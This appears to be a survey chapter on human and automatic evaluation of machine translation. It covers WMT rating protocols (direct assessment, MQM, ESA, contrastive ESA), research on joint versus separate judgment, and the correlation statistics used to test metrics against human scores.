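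### Expert raters and the 2020 campaign

By 2020, WMT's judges could see the surrounding document when they rated a segment, but the rankings were still doubtful. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) showed this by re-evaluating part of that year's campaign. The study used ten translations of each test set, which had 1,418 segments for English–German and 2,000 for Chinese–English. Most came from top-ranked systems, but three of the English–German and two of the Chinese–English translations were by people.

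Freitag and colleagues compared WMT's own scores with three new evaluations. Crowd workers rated each segment from 0 ("nonsense") to 6 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). Six professional translators did the same, and six others marked errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The last two columns of the table below show where the human translations ranked.

| Protocol | Raters | English–German | Chinese–English |
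|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, 0–100 rating | Researchers and translators (English–German), crowd workers (Chinese–English) | 1st, 4th, 10th | 9th of 9 (one not rated) |
| 0–6 rating | Crowd workers | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 2nd, 7th |
| 0–6 rating | Professional translators | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |
| MQM | Professional translators | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |

Only the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Crowd workers did not rank all the human translations below the machine translations, though, and one human English–German translation came first in all four evaluations.

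Both 0–6 evaluations showed raters the whole document, so comparing them isolates the effect of expertise fairly well. The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd workers one, but extra ratings only reduce random error. The crowd workers hardly distinguished the English–German translations, with averages from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

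The three groups of raters disagreed most about a translation that linguists had produced by paraphrasing an existing one as freely as they could. WMT's judges ranked it last of ten, the crowd workers ranked it fifth, and the professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think that non-experts prefer literal translations because these are easier to check against the source. A reward model trained on non-experts' ratings would probably learn the same preference.

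Switching from the 0–6 scale to MQM made much less difference. Two different groups of professionals put the systems in almost the same order. Freitag and colleagues point out that the gap between humans and machines is larger under MQM, but MQM scores are also more spread out. For Chinese–English, the gap between the lower-ranked human translation and the best machine is 0.26 points on the 0–6 scale and 1.41 points under MQM. Both gaps are 58% of the distance between the best and worst of the ten translations on its scale. For English–German, the gap grows from 20% of that distance to 27%.

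Document context cannot explain any of these differences, because all four evaluations provided it. Freitag and colleagues also did not isolate the effect of the 0–100 scale, because WMT's evaluation differed from the crowd workers' 0–6 ratings in the number of ratings and the rater pool, and its Chinese–English judges saw a reference instead of the source. So the evidence against direct assessment is mostly evidence against using non-expert raters and judging sentences in isolation. Professionals who rated translations on a simple scale ranked the systems about as well as professionals who marked errors.

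For single segments, however, the two expert evaluations had a Kendall correlation of about 0.5. Kendall's tau compares how two sets of scores order each pair of items. It is 1 if they always agree and −1 if they always disagree, so 0.5 means that, ignoring ties, the two evaluations ordered three out of four pairs the same way.

### How MQM turns errors into a score

MQM came out of European research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018, and Freitag and colleagues adapted it for comparing systems. A rater reads the segments in order, as part of the document. For each error, the rater does three things:

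- highlights the words affected
- picks a category, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar, punctuation or awkward style
- picks a severity.

An error is major if it may mislead the reader or appears in a prominent place, and minor if it is noticeable but doesn't lose any meaning. Raters can also record a neutral remark, which carries no penalty. They mark at most five errors per segment, and if the text is too garbled to pick out separate errors, they mark all of it as "non-translation".

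The rater never chooses a number. The score follows from the marks:

$$\text{MQM}=25N+5M+m+0.1\,p$$

Here $N$ is 1 for a non-translation and 0 otherwise, $M$ is the number of major errors, $p$ is the number of minor punctuation errors, and $m$ is the number of other minor errors. Scores range from 0 to 25, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a rater marks a major mistranslation, an awkward phrase (minor) and a wrong quotation mark (minor punctuation). The score is 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. A second rater also marks the quotation mark, but calls the mistranslation minor and doesn't object to the phrase, which gives 1.1. A third agrees with the first but overlooks the quotation mark, which gives 6. The segment's score is the average, 4.4. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the mistranslation is called major or minor, a difference of four points.

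Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 after trying values from 1 to 10, because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with clear differences between them. They did not derive it from how much errors bother readers.

### Error Span Annotation

MQM needs trained experts, who are expensive and hard to find for many languages. WMT therefore kept direct assessment for its main campaign, and in 2022 added descriptions of the quality levels to the scale. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, proposed a compromise, ESA. The annotator marks each error as minor or major, without categorizing it, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marked errors still in view.

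The annotator's score is used as the rating, and marking errors helps the annotator score more carefully. Scoring directly avoids two problems with adding up errors. A long segment gets a worse total than a short one of the same quality, and one mistake can be marked several times. In one example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data. The wrong verb also led to a wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked two errors for one mistake and gave the sentence 70.

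Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 12 English–German systems and a human translation from the 2023 campaign. They ran ESA twice with different annotators and MQM once, and used WMT's existing MQM scores as the standard. ESA ranked 74 of 78 pairs of systems (94.9%) in the same order as these scores, and the repeated MQM evaluation agreed with them equally often. Direct assessment with the added descriptions did worse, and unlike WMT's MQM scores, it did not place the human translation in a separate group from the systems.

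ESA was also cheaper. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM, and MQM experts earned twice as much per hour. On these figures, an ESA segment cost about a third as much in wages as an MQM segment.

None of the protocols agreed well with WMT's MQM scores on individual segments. Kendall correlations were 0.23 and 0.25 for the two ESA runs, 0.21 for direct assessment and 0.19 for the repeated MQM evaluation. ESA was therefore only slightly better than direct assessment, the protocol it was meant to replace, as a source of individual scores for training a reward model.

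Annotators also often disagreed with their own earlier judgments. When MQM annotators judged the same documents again two months later, they marked overlapping errors only 29% of the time, and gave the error the same severity and detailed category 8% of the time. The evidence is mixed on whether ESA annotators were more consistent with themselves, as Kocmi and colleagues concluded. The Pearson correlation between an annotator's old and new scores was higher for ESA (0.40, versus 0.19 for MQM), but the Kendall correlation was higher for MQM (0.21, versus 0.15 for ESA).

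WMT began using ESA soon afterwards. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) tested an automatic metric on WMT's 2024 data, which included ESA scores for nine language pairs and MQM scores for three.

### Harsh raters and stable rankings

Some raters are harsher than others even when they are marking errors. In the Chinese–English data of Freitag and colleagues, the most lenient professional gave an average MQM score of 3.50 and the harshest 6.27. That 2.77-point gap is larger than the 2.42-point gap between the best and worst translations. It did little harm because each rater scored all ten translations of every document they worked on, so a harsh rater penalized all ten.

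Campaigns that compare different languages can't use this solution, because few people can judge them all. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) describes a shared calibration set instead. In addition to their normal work, all annotators rate the same English translations against English references. If the agreed average for the set is 3.0 and an annotator's average is 3.2, the organisers subtract 0.2 from all of that annotator's scores. Unlike standardisation, this works even if some annotators see better translations than others. But it only corrects for how generous or harsh an annotator is overall, not for a failure to notice errors that others see.

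Annotators also change their standards as they work. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) cite Rebecca Knowles and Chi-kiu Lo's 2025 finding that absolute scores are noisy when annotators see translations in isolation, and their argument that more context improves calibration. Zouhar and colleagues add that many annotation tools make this worse because annotators can't correct earlier scores after discovering a new kind of error. The original direct assessment procedure deliberately prevented such corrections.

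Annotators can disagree and still produce a reliable ranking. According to Kocmi and colleagues, Parker Riley and co-authors showed in 2024 that annotators can use different strategies and still do the task equally well. This is a reason to test whether repeating an evaluation gives the same ranking. Freitag and colleagues simulated such repeats by resampling their MQM scores. To reach an expected Kendall correlation of 0.9 with the full ranking, they needed 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. With a fixed budget, it was better to rate three consecutive sentences from many documents than longer stretches of fewer documents. Using the same sentences for every system also helped, as did using the same raters.

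The Microsoft team's repeated campaigns all produced the same ranking because they used the same design, with crowd workers rating isolated sentences, so the ranking could be stable and still be wrong.

### When machines overtake the reference on accuracy

MQM's weights suited systems whose main fault was getting the meaning wrong. In 2020, the best English–German system lost 1.40 points per segment to accuracy errors, while the two ordinary human translations lost 0.47 and 0.58. Raters marked 24% of accuracy errors as major but only 2% of fluency errors, so nearly all fluency errors carried a penalty of one point or less. ESA's scale also emphasizes meaning, because its labels describe how much of it the translation preserves.

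Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that this emphasis is now out of date. In their protocol, RATE, annotators sort errors into about ten categories, grade their severity from 1 to 5, and then score accuracy and fluency separately. Thirteen professional translators used it on 497 English–Russian segments from the 2024 campaign, each with a human reference and translations from seven leading systems.

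| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 |

The human reference and Dubformer, a commercial system, have practically equal averages, although the human reference is more fluent and Dubformer is more accurate. A reward based only on accuracy would score both machine systems above the human translation, and one based only on fluency would score them below it.

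The evidence that machines have overtaken people on accuracy is limited. Only two of the seven systems scored above the reference, and the comparison used a single reference for one language pair. Human translations differ in quality, as the 2020 data show, so beating one of them doesn't show that a system beats good translators in general. Several of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system came third of eight on fluency and sixth on accuracy, so the company benefits when fluency counts for more.

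Other evidence does suggest that human translations no longer automatically rank first. When Zouhar and colleagues re-evaluated English–Japanese translations from the 2025 campaign, annotators who saw one translation at a time gave a professional translation 75.5 out of 100, which put it fifth of ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 80.4. Because each translation received only one score, we can't tell whether the professional translation lost on accuracy or whether it lost despite being more fluent.

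Popov and colleagues also compared WMT's ESA annotations with ESA annotations by their own staff, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but were not required to have a translation degree.

| Annotations | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Distinct groups of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA, WMT | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| ESA, in-house staff | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
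| RATE, professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The last column shows how many statistically distinct groups the eight translations formed under the annual campaign's method, using the 0 to 100 scores (for RATE, the average of accuracy and fluency). Most of the improvement came between the first two rows, which led Popov and colleagues to suggest that choosing the right annotators may matter more than choosing the protocol. However, the protocol also differed slightly between those rows, because the in-house staff had extra examples of errors and saw all eight translations of a segment together, which could also have helped them find errors.

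Different people used ESA and RATE, so the last two rows can't show whether RATE itself is better. Marking more errors isn't necessarily better either, since some may be matters of taste. But the professionals' marks overlapped with 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, while WMT's annotators had found only 21% of the professionals'. WMT's annotators seem to have marked mostly real problems but missed many others.

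### The 2025 and 2026 campaigns

ESA remained the standard protocol for the 2025 campaign. That August, the organisers published an automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They warned that human evaluation would replace it, because automatic scores may favour systems that use similar scores to choose among their own translations. The organisers also tried to make the test harder, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

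For 2026, WMT replaced ESA with contrastive ESA, in which annotators mark and score several translations of the same source on one screen (WMT, 2026). People would evaluate every submitted system, and automatic metrics would no longer eliminate the weaker ones beforehand, according to *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026). To keep this affordable, the organisers planned to show annotators fewer translations from weaker systems as scores came in. WMT also changed its references. Any it provided were machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed.

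## Does seeing competing translations make scores more reliable?

Contrastive ESA combines the two kinds of judgment by letting annotators compare the translations on the screen while giving each one its own score. The comparison is meant to make the scores more consistent without hiding cases where all the translations are bad.

### Joint and separate evaluation

Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see several options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they see only one. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but those who saw only the intact one offered more, on average, than those who saw only the torn one. Every student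 answered with a price, so the reversal came from what they saw, not the kind of answer they gave.

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. When people see a second dictionary, they can compare the number of entries, so they give that number more weight.

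If this is right, telling people what range to expect should work as well as showing them a competitor. Hsee tested this with two CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

| What students knew about distortion | What they saw | Low-distortion player | High-capacity player |
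|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Both players | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | One player | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Both players | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | One player | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range, the reversal disappeared. In another experiment that Hsee and colleagues report, students rated an applicant from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam. When they knew nothing about the exam's scale, they rated an applicant with 1,400 points only slightly higher on average than one with 1,100 (5.8 against 5.1). When they knew that 1,400 was the best possible score and 1,100 the worst, the average ratings were 8.3 and 3.0.

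Something similar probably happens with translations. Clumsy grammar is obvious in a single translation, but an annotator may notice a missing nuance or a second-best term only after seeing a translation that gets it right. The experiments show that joint evaluation changes what people pay attention to, but not that it is more accurate. Most readers of a translation never see an alternative, so a flaw that only a comparison reveals may matter less to them than it does to the annotator.

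### RankME and EASL

In 2018, two groups of researchers turned this idea into protocols for judging text. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) took 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, and had three crowd workers judge each output in three ways. The first was a 6-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which workers score an output relative to a reference sentence with a fixed score, so an output that seems twice as good gets twice the score. The third, RankME, also uses magnitude estimation, but workers judge the competing outputs together.

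The table shows the intraclass correlation for workers who judged each quality in a separate task. This correlation measures agreement between raters and is 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Quality judged | 6-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The last two columns differ mainly in whether workers saw the outputs together, and agreement was higher when they did. But this advantage depended on asking about one quality at a time. When workers judged all three qualities in one task, RankME produced less agreement than plain magnitude estimation on overall quality (0.10 against 0.22), and less than the 6-point scale on informativeness (0.72 against 0.93). The comparison covered only three systems, so it is hard to say how general either pattern is.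 RankME did work with more systems in a competition described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), where crowd workers used it to judge 20 systems and a baseline, five outputs at a time.

Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, proposed EASL, in which annotators score five items per screen from 0 to 100. A program then decides which items need more scores. It represents each item's quality by a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. After each score $s$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the program updates them:

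$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha+s,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta+(1-s)$$

The estimate of the item's quality is the peak of the curve, $(\alpha-1)/(\alpha+\beta-2)$. After $n$ scores, the numerator is their sum and the denominator is $n$, so the estimate is the average score. The distribution is mainly useful for choosing what to show next. The program picks the items with the widest curves, which are the most uncertain, and tends to place them beside items of similar estimated quality.

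Sakaguchi and Van Durme compared EASL with direct assessment on two tasks with known answers, rating how common a verb is and how liberal or conservative a statement is. EASL with about two scores per item matched direct assessment with three. It also recovered WMT's official 2016 ranking of ten German–English systems with fewer scores. However, EASL both showed annotators several items together and selected uncertain items for them to score, so the saving can't be attributed to joint evaluation alone.

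The political statements also show why it helps to ask for scores when several items are already on the screen. When Sakaguchi and Van Durme used only the order of the items, the estimates bunched towards the middle. The statement at the liberal end of the scale (100) came out at 76 and the one at the conservative end (0) at 30, whereas EASL put them at 92 and 7. Stretching the estimates afterwards would not help in general, because comparisons cannot show whether every statement in the dataset is liberal. Reward models trained on preferences have the same missing constant.

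### The same translators under three protocols

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, ran the closest thing to a direct test with experts. Professional translators evaluated news translations from the 2023 campaign in three ways:

- ordinary MQM, with one translation at a time
- side-by-side MQM, in which they marked errors in two translations at once
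- side-by-side ranking, in which they said which of two translations was better or much better, or that they were about the same.

The same three people judged each translation under all three protocols. For each language pair, Song and colleagues chose five pairs of systems that an automatic metric could not separate, so the comparisons were hard. To compare the protocols fairly, they converted all the judgments into "first better", "tie" or "second better", then calculated Krippendorff's alpha on these labels.

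| Languages | MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Of the four gains, only the one for side-by-side MQM in English–German is large. Plain ranking beat MQM there by less than 0.01. Song and colleagues acknowledge that neither side-by-side protocol significantly increased agreement between these experts. The conversion may also slightly disadvantage ordinary MQM. Two MQM scores tie only if they are identical, so a single extra comma error turns a tie into a preference.

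For English–German, plain ranking was more reliable than MQM on short segments but less reliable on long ones, which the average does not show. In the shortest third of the segments, which had about 11 words each, alpha was 0.31 for ranking and 0.19 for MQM. In the longest third, with about 129 words each, it was 0.16 for ranking and 0.23 for MQM. WMT's rankings had also become less reliable as sentences got longer. Two long passages are hard to compare without notes, and the errors marked in MQM serve as notes.

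Side-by-side MQM more clearly improved how consistently annotators marked the same mistake. Two systems often produce the same wrong phrase, which an annotator should mark in both translations. Under ordinary MQM, annotators did this for 27% of shared errors in Chinese–English and 45% in English–German, compared with 68% and 79% under side-by-side MQM.

Song and colleagues found that consistency also rose, by 20 and 18 percentage points, for pairs of systems that never appeared together, so some of the improvement did not come from seeing both translations at once. They suggest that working side by side sharpened the annotators' standards in general. Experience may also have contributed, since the ordinary MQM data came from 2023 and the side-by-side data from 2024. Subtracting this rise leaves a gain of about 21 points for Chinese–English and 16 for English–German, which is still substantial.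 Consistency matters for training because a reward model learns nothing from a phrase that annotators penalise in one translation and ignore in another. However, an annotator who overlooks an error in both translations is also consistent, so higher consistency does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

Song and colleagues estimate that plain ranking costs about a third less than MQM. They think it misses subtle differences between systems because annotators often declared ties, but their significance tests don't support this. At the 5% level, plain ranking separated eight of the ten pairs of systems, while each version of MQM separated six. It ordered only one pair differently from the other two protocols, and its difference between those two systems was not significant. The cheapest protocol therefore ranked systems about as well as the others, but it doesn't locate errors or measure absolute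 quality.

### One to four translations on a screen

Zouhar and colleagues tested contrastive ESA by varying how many translations professional annotators saw at once. The main experiment covered 97 English–Japanese segments, each with nine machine translations and one human translation. The researchers added duplicates to see whether annotators would give identical translations the same score.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between annotators | Gap within one annotator | Ranking stability | Errors marked per segment |
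|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 ± 1.1 | 9.7 ± 1.5 | 0.802 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 ± 1.0 | 14.1 ± 2.4 | 0.786 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 ± 1.1 | 10.5 ± 1.9 | 0.813 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 ± 1.0 | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 0.797 | 1.6 |

The gaps are average differences in points on the 100-point scale, and smaller is better. They are shown with 99% confidence intervals. Ranking stability is the average Kendall correlation between the ranking of systems based on part of the data and the ranking based on all of it.

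Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations, which cut annotation time by 31%. They also conclude that it improves quality, but the evidence for that is weaker. The gap between annotators was clearly smaller than with one translation only when they saw three. With two or four, the intervals overlap with the interval for one. Annotators were no more consistent with themselves when they saw three translations than when they saw one, and clearly less consistent when they saw two. Ranking stability rose from 0.802 to 0.813, which is equivalent to ordering an extra quarter of a pair correctly out of 45 pairs of systems.

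The gap between annotators may have shrunk only because they used a narrower part of the scale. It fell by 15% with three translations on the screen instead of one, while the gap between the average scores of the best and worst systems fell by 17%, from 22.4 points to 18.7. When everyone uses a narrower range, their scores move closer together even if they are no better at telling good translations from bad ones.

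Annotators worked faster when they saw several translations together, but they also marked fewer errors. One argument for showing translations together is that a mistake in one helps people find mistakes in another. If annotators had spent as long per marked error as before, marking fewer errors would account for about two thirds of the time saved. Nobody checked whether they had overlooked real errors or whether the comparison had kept them from marking false ones.

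The experiment may understate the effect of isolation, because annotators in the one-translation condition still saw all the translations of a document on successive screens. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge options in sequence can remember the earlier ones, so judging in sequence is not purely separate evaluation.

Better instructions may help as much as showing several translations at once. In a smaller experiment with four translations of each segment, Zouhar and colleagues compared ordinary ESA with their new protocol, showing one translation at a time in both. The new protocol had a tutorial, five-point steps, and a description of each part of the scale. The gap between annotators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, nearly as much as it fell in the main experiment when annotators saw three translations instead of one. This fits Hsee's finding that people who know the scale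 rely less on comparison with a competitor.

### Scores that depend on the display

Averaged over the ten translations, scores were 72.9 when annotators saw one translation at a time, 79.7 with two, 76.9 with three and 76.8 with four. The translations were the same throughout, so scores are comparable only if annotators saw the same number at once. DeepSeek-V3, which ranked sixth when translations were shown alone, averaged 80.7 when they were shown in pairs, higher than the 80.4 that the top system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received alone. A reward model trained on a mixture of the two datasets would partly learn the effect of how many translations were shown, unless the developers first standardised the scores for each display.

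The order of the systems changed much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb, another machine translation system, took the first two places in every setting, and the bottom two systems also stayed the same. In the middle, Command A fell from third place to fifth and the human translation rose from fifth to third when annotators saw three or four translations instead of one. The human translation trailed Gemini by 4.9 points when annotators saw one translation, 1.9 when they saw three, and 1.4 when they saw four. Perhaps its strengths are hard to appreciate without a comparison, but one human translation isn't enough to establish that.

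Showing competing translations at all mattered more than which ones were shown. A stronger competitor lowered a translation's score by about 0.5 points on average, and by at most 1.4 in any of the researchers' comparisons. Because the researchers assigned competitors at random, this bias largely cancels out in a system's average score. It remains in the scores of individual translations, which reward models learn from, but it is much smaller than a 17-point gap between annotators.

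### A metric that sees other translations

Automatic metrics normally score one translation at a time. *COMET-poly* (Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives a metric a competing translation as well, as the annotators had. It extends COMET, a neural network trained by regression to predict human scores. COMET converts the source and the translation into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and computes a score from them. The new version also receives the vector of another translation of the same source and its differences from the first translation's vector.

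The researchers trained both versions on direct assessment scores and tested them on ESA scores from 2024, without showing either a reference. One extra translation raised the Kendall correlation with human scores from 0.079 to 0.127. Ignoring ties, this means the metric ordered about 56% of pairs the way people did, up from 54%. A second extra translation helped further, but more than two added little.

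The extra translation did not need to be good. It helped most when the translation being scored was bad, and scoring improved most clearly for translations with wrong numbers, untranslated text or unnecessary explanations, and for refusals to translate. The other translation usually did not contain the same error, so the metric could use it as a rough substitute for a reference. When the metric already had a human reference, the gain was much smaller, from 0.166 to 0.180.

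Züfle and colleagues also tried giving the metric a human-scored translation of a different but similar sentence, which brought the correlation to 0.116. Like the descriptions on the annotators' scale, such an example shows what a given score means without providing a competing translation of the same sentence. A large language model prompted to score translations started with a higher correlation, 0.199, which fell to 0.185 when it was also given another translation.

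The version of COMET that takes competing translations as input works only when other translations of the same sentence are available. They are available in a benchmark and in a training algorithm that samples several outputs for each source. In training, however, the reward for one translation would depend on which others the algorithm happened to sample.

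## How are automatic metrics tested against human judgments, and what can go wrong?

WMT tests automatic metrics as well as translation systems. Every campaign produces thousands of translations with human scores. Metric developers use their metrics to score the same translations without knowing the human scores, and the organisers measure how closely each metric agrees with the annotators. Researchers call this meta-evaluation.

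Researchers measure agreement at two levels. At the system level, they average a metric's scores for each translation system and check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. At the segment level, they check whether it ranks individual translations as people do. As with human ratings, random errors largely cancel out in the system averages, but training depends mainly on the scores of single outputs. Improving agreement at one level can also reduce it at the other. Tan and Monz cite work on MetricX, a family of Google metrics, where training on standardised human ratings improved segment-level agreement but could reduce system-level agreement.

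### Pearson's correlation, Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy

Pearson's correlation measures how close two sets of scores come to a straight-line relationship:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the human score of system or translation $i$, $m_i$ is the metric's score, and $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are the averages. The result is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

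Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy use only the order of the scores. Take every pair of items, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that the metric and the annotators put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{C+D}$$

Both statistics contain the same information, and neither depends on how large the gaps between scores are.

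### Ratings turned back into rankings

When WMT adopted direct assessment in 2017, most translations got only one or two ratings, which was too few to test metrics on single segments. So for several years, the organisers turned the ratings back into rankings. If the ratings of two translations of the same segment were at least 25 points apart, the higher-rated one counted as the winner. They discarded the other pairs and computed a version of Kendall's tau on the remaining ones.

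The margin was supposed to remove pairs whose order might be due to chance, but it also removed the hard cases. A metric could do well without telling two good translations apart, and pairs of good translations became more common as systems improved. The margin also left some noise. Annotators in the contrastive ESA experiment differed by about 20 points on the same translation, so a 25-point gap between ratings from different people might mostly reflect how harshly each person rated.

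### One bad system

At the system level, WMT relied on Pearson's correlation, which a single very bad system can inflate. In this invented campaign, a metric ranks the four good systems in exactly the wrong order:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 31 |
| B | 82 | 32 |
| C | 81 | 33 |
| D | 80 | 34 |
| E | 40 | 10 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.985 for all five systems, but −1 when system E is excluded. The high correlation is evidence only that the metric can distinguish a terrible system from the others, which people can do without a metric.

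*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur et al., 2020) drew attention to this problem. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) cites it for the influence of outliers and adds that Pearson's correlation assumes a constant slope between the two sets of scores.

In 2021, *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi et al.) proposed using pairwise accuracy for systems instead. The title refers to the usual reason for using a metric, which is to decide whether a new system is better than the old one. WMT used pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023. In the example, the metric gets 4 of 10 pairs right, or 40%. All four involve system E, so an outlier still makes some pairs easy to get right, but it no longer hides the metric's mistakes on the other six.

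### How ties change the winner

Under MQM, every translation in which the annotator finds no errors gets a score of 0, so good systems produce many translations with the same score. Kendall's tau needs a rule for handling these ties, and the choice of rule can determine which metric ranks highest.

Suppose an annotator scores five translations of one sentence with MQM, where lower is better. A regression metric scores each translation out of 100, where higher is better. An error-marking metric adds up penalties, as MQM does.

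| Translation | Annotator's penalty | Regression metric | Error-marking metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 91 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 45 | 5 |

The annotator ties three of the ten pairs and orders the other seven. The regression metric never ties, and it orders six of those seven pairs correctly but reverses D and E. The error-marking metric misses the minor error in D, so it ties D with A, B and C. It orders the four pairs that include E correctly and ties the same three pairs as the annotator.

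| Statistic | Regression metric | Error-marking metric |
|---|---|---|
| Tau for converted rankings | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Tau-b | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy with credit for ties | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy with tie calibration | 0.90 | 0.70 |

WMT's version of tau for converted rankings left out pairs that people tied and counted a tie by the metric as an error. The error-marking metric therefore scores (4 − 3)/7 and gets no credit for giving three equally good translations the same score.

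Tau-b divides by the number of pairs that each side ordered:

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{N_h N_m}}$$

where $N_h$ is the number of pairs that the annotator did not tie and $N_m$ the number that the metric did not tie. The regression metric gets $5/\sqrt{7\times 10}$ and the error-marking metric gets $4/\sqrt{7\times 4}$. The error-marking metric now wins, partly because its three unjustified ties make the denominator smaller. Tau-b is still in use, for example in IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 competition for metrics that score translated speech.

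Daniel Deutsch and co-authors proposed a simpler approach in 2023. In each pair, the first translation wins, the second wins, or they tie. Accuracy is the share of all pairs for which the metric's outcome matches the annotator's. The regression metric scores 6/10 and the error-marking metric scores 7/10.

But a metric that gives scores like 93.1 and 93.2 almost never produces ties, even when the difference is meaningless. Deutsch and co-authors therefore added tie calibration, which treats any gap up to a threshold as a tie and chooses the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy. With a threshold of 4 points, the regression metric correctly ties A, B and C and gets nine pairs right. No threshold helps the error-marking metric, because tie calibration can create ties but not break them. The regression metric is therefore again the more accurate of the two, although neither metric's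 scores have changed.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy has a weakness of its own. If two systems are practically equal, their order in the human evaluation is close to a coin toss, but a metric loses as much for getting it wrong as for confusing an excellent system with a terrible one. Brian Thompson and co-authors introduced soft pairwise accuracy in 2024 to correct this, and it has since been WMT's system-level statistic:

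$$\text{SPA}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(1-|p^{h}_k-p^{m}_k|\bigr)$$

where $K$ is the number of pairs of systems, and $p^{h}_k$ and $p^{m}_k$ are the p-values for pair $k$ from the human scores and from the metric's scores. They come from a one-sided test, so a value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that it is clearly worse, and a value around 0.5 that the data cannot separate the two.

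Suppose the human scores give a p-value of 0.45. A metric with a p-value of 0.55 ranks the systems in the opposite order, so it scores 0 under ordinary pairwise accuracy but 0.90 under the soft version. A metric with a p-value of 0.01 ranks them in the same order as the human scores, so it scores 1 under the ordinary version, but it scores only 0.56 under the soft version because it indicates a clear difference that people did not find.

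The switch changed little about which metrics ranked highest. Lavie and colleagues computed both statistics for the 2025 campaign and got very similar scores and rankings, but the soft version separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10.

### Metrics that should fail

In 2024, Stefano Perrella and co-authors built sentinel metrics to check the methods used to evaluate metrics. Sentinel metrics deliberately lack information needed to judge a translation. One gets only the source sentence and predicts how good its translation will be. Another gets only the translation. If a sentinel metric ranks high, its rank must come from something other than the ability to judge translations.

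The source-only sentinel reveals a problem with pooling translations of different sentences before measuring agreement. Some sentences are harder to translate than others, so a metric that gives hard sentences lower scores will correlate with human scores even if it cannot distinguish good translations from bad ones. Perrella and co-authors recommended comparing only translations of the same segment, which WMT now does. They also found that accuracy with tie calibration favours metrics with continuous scores, as in the invented example.

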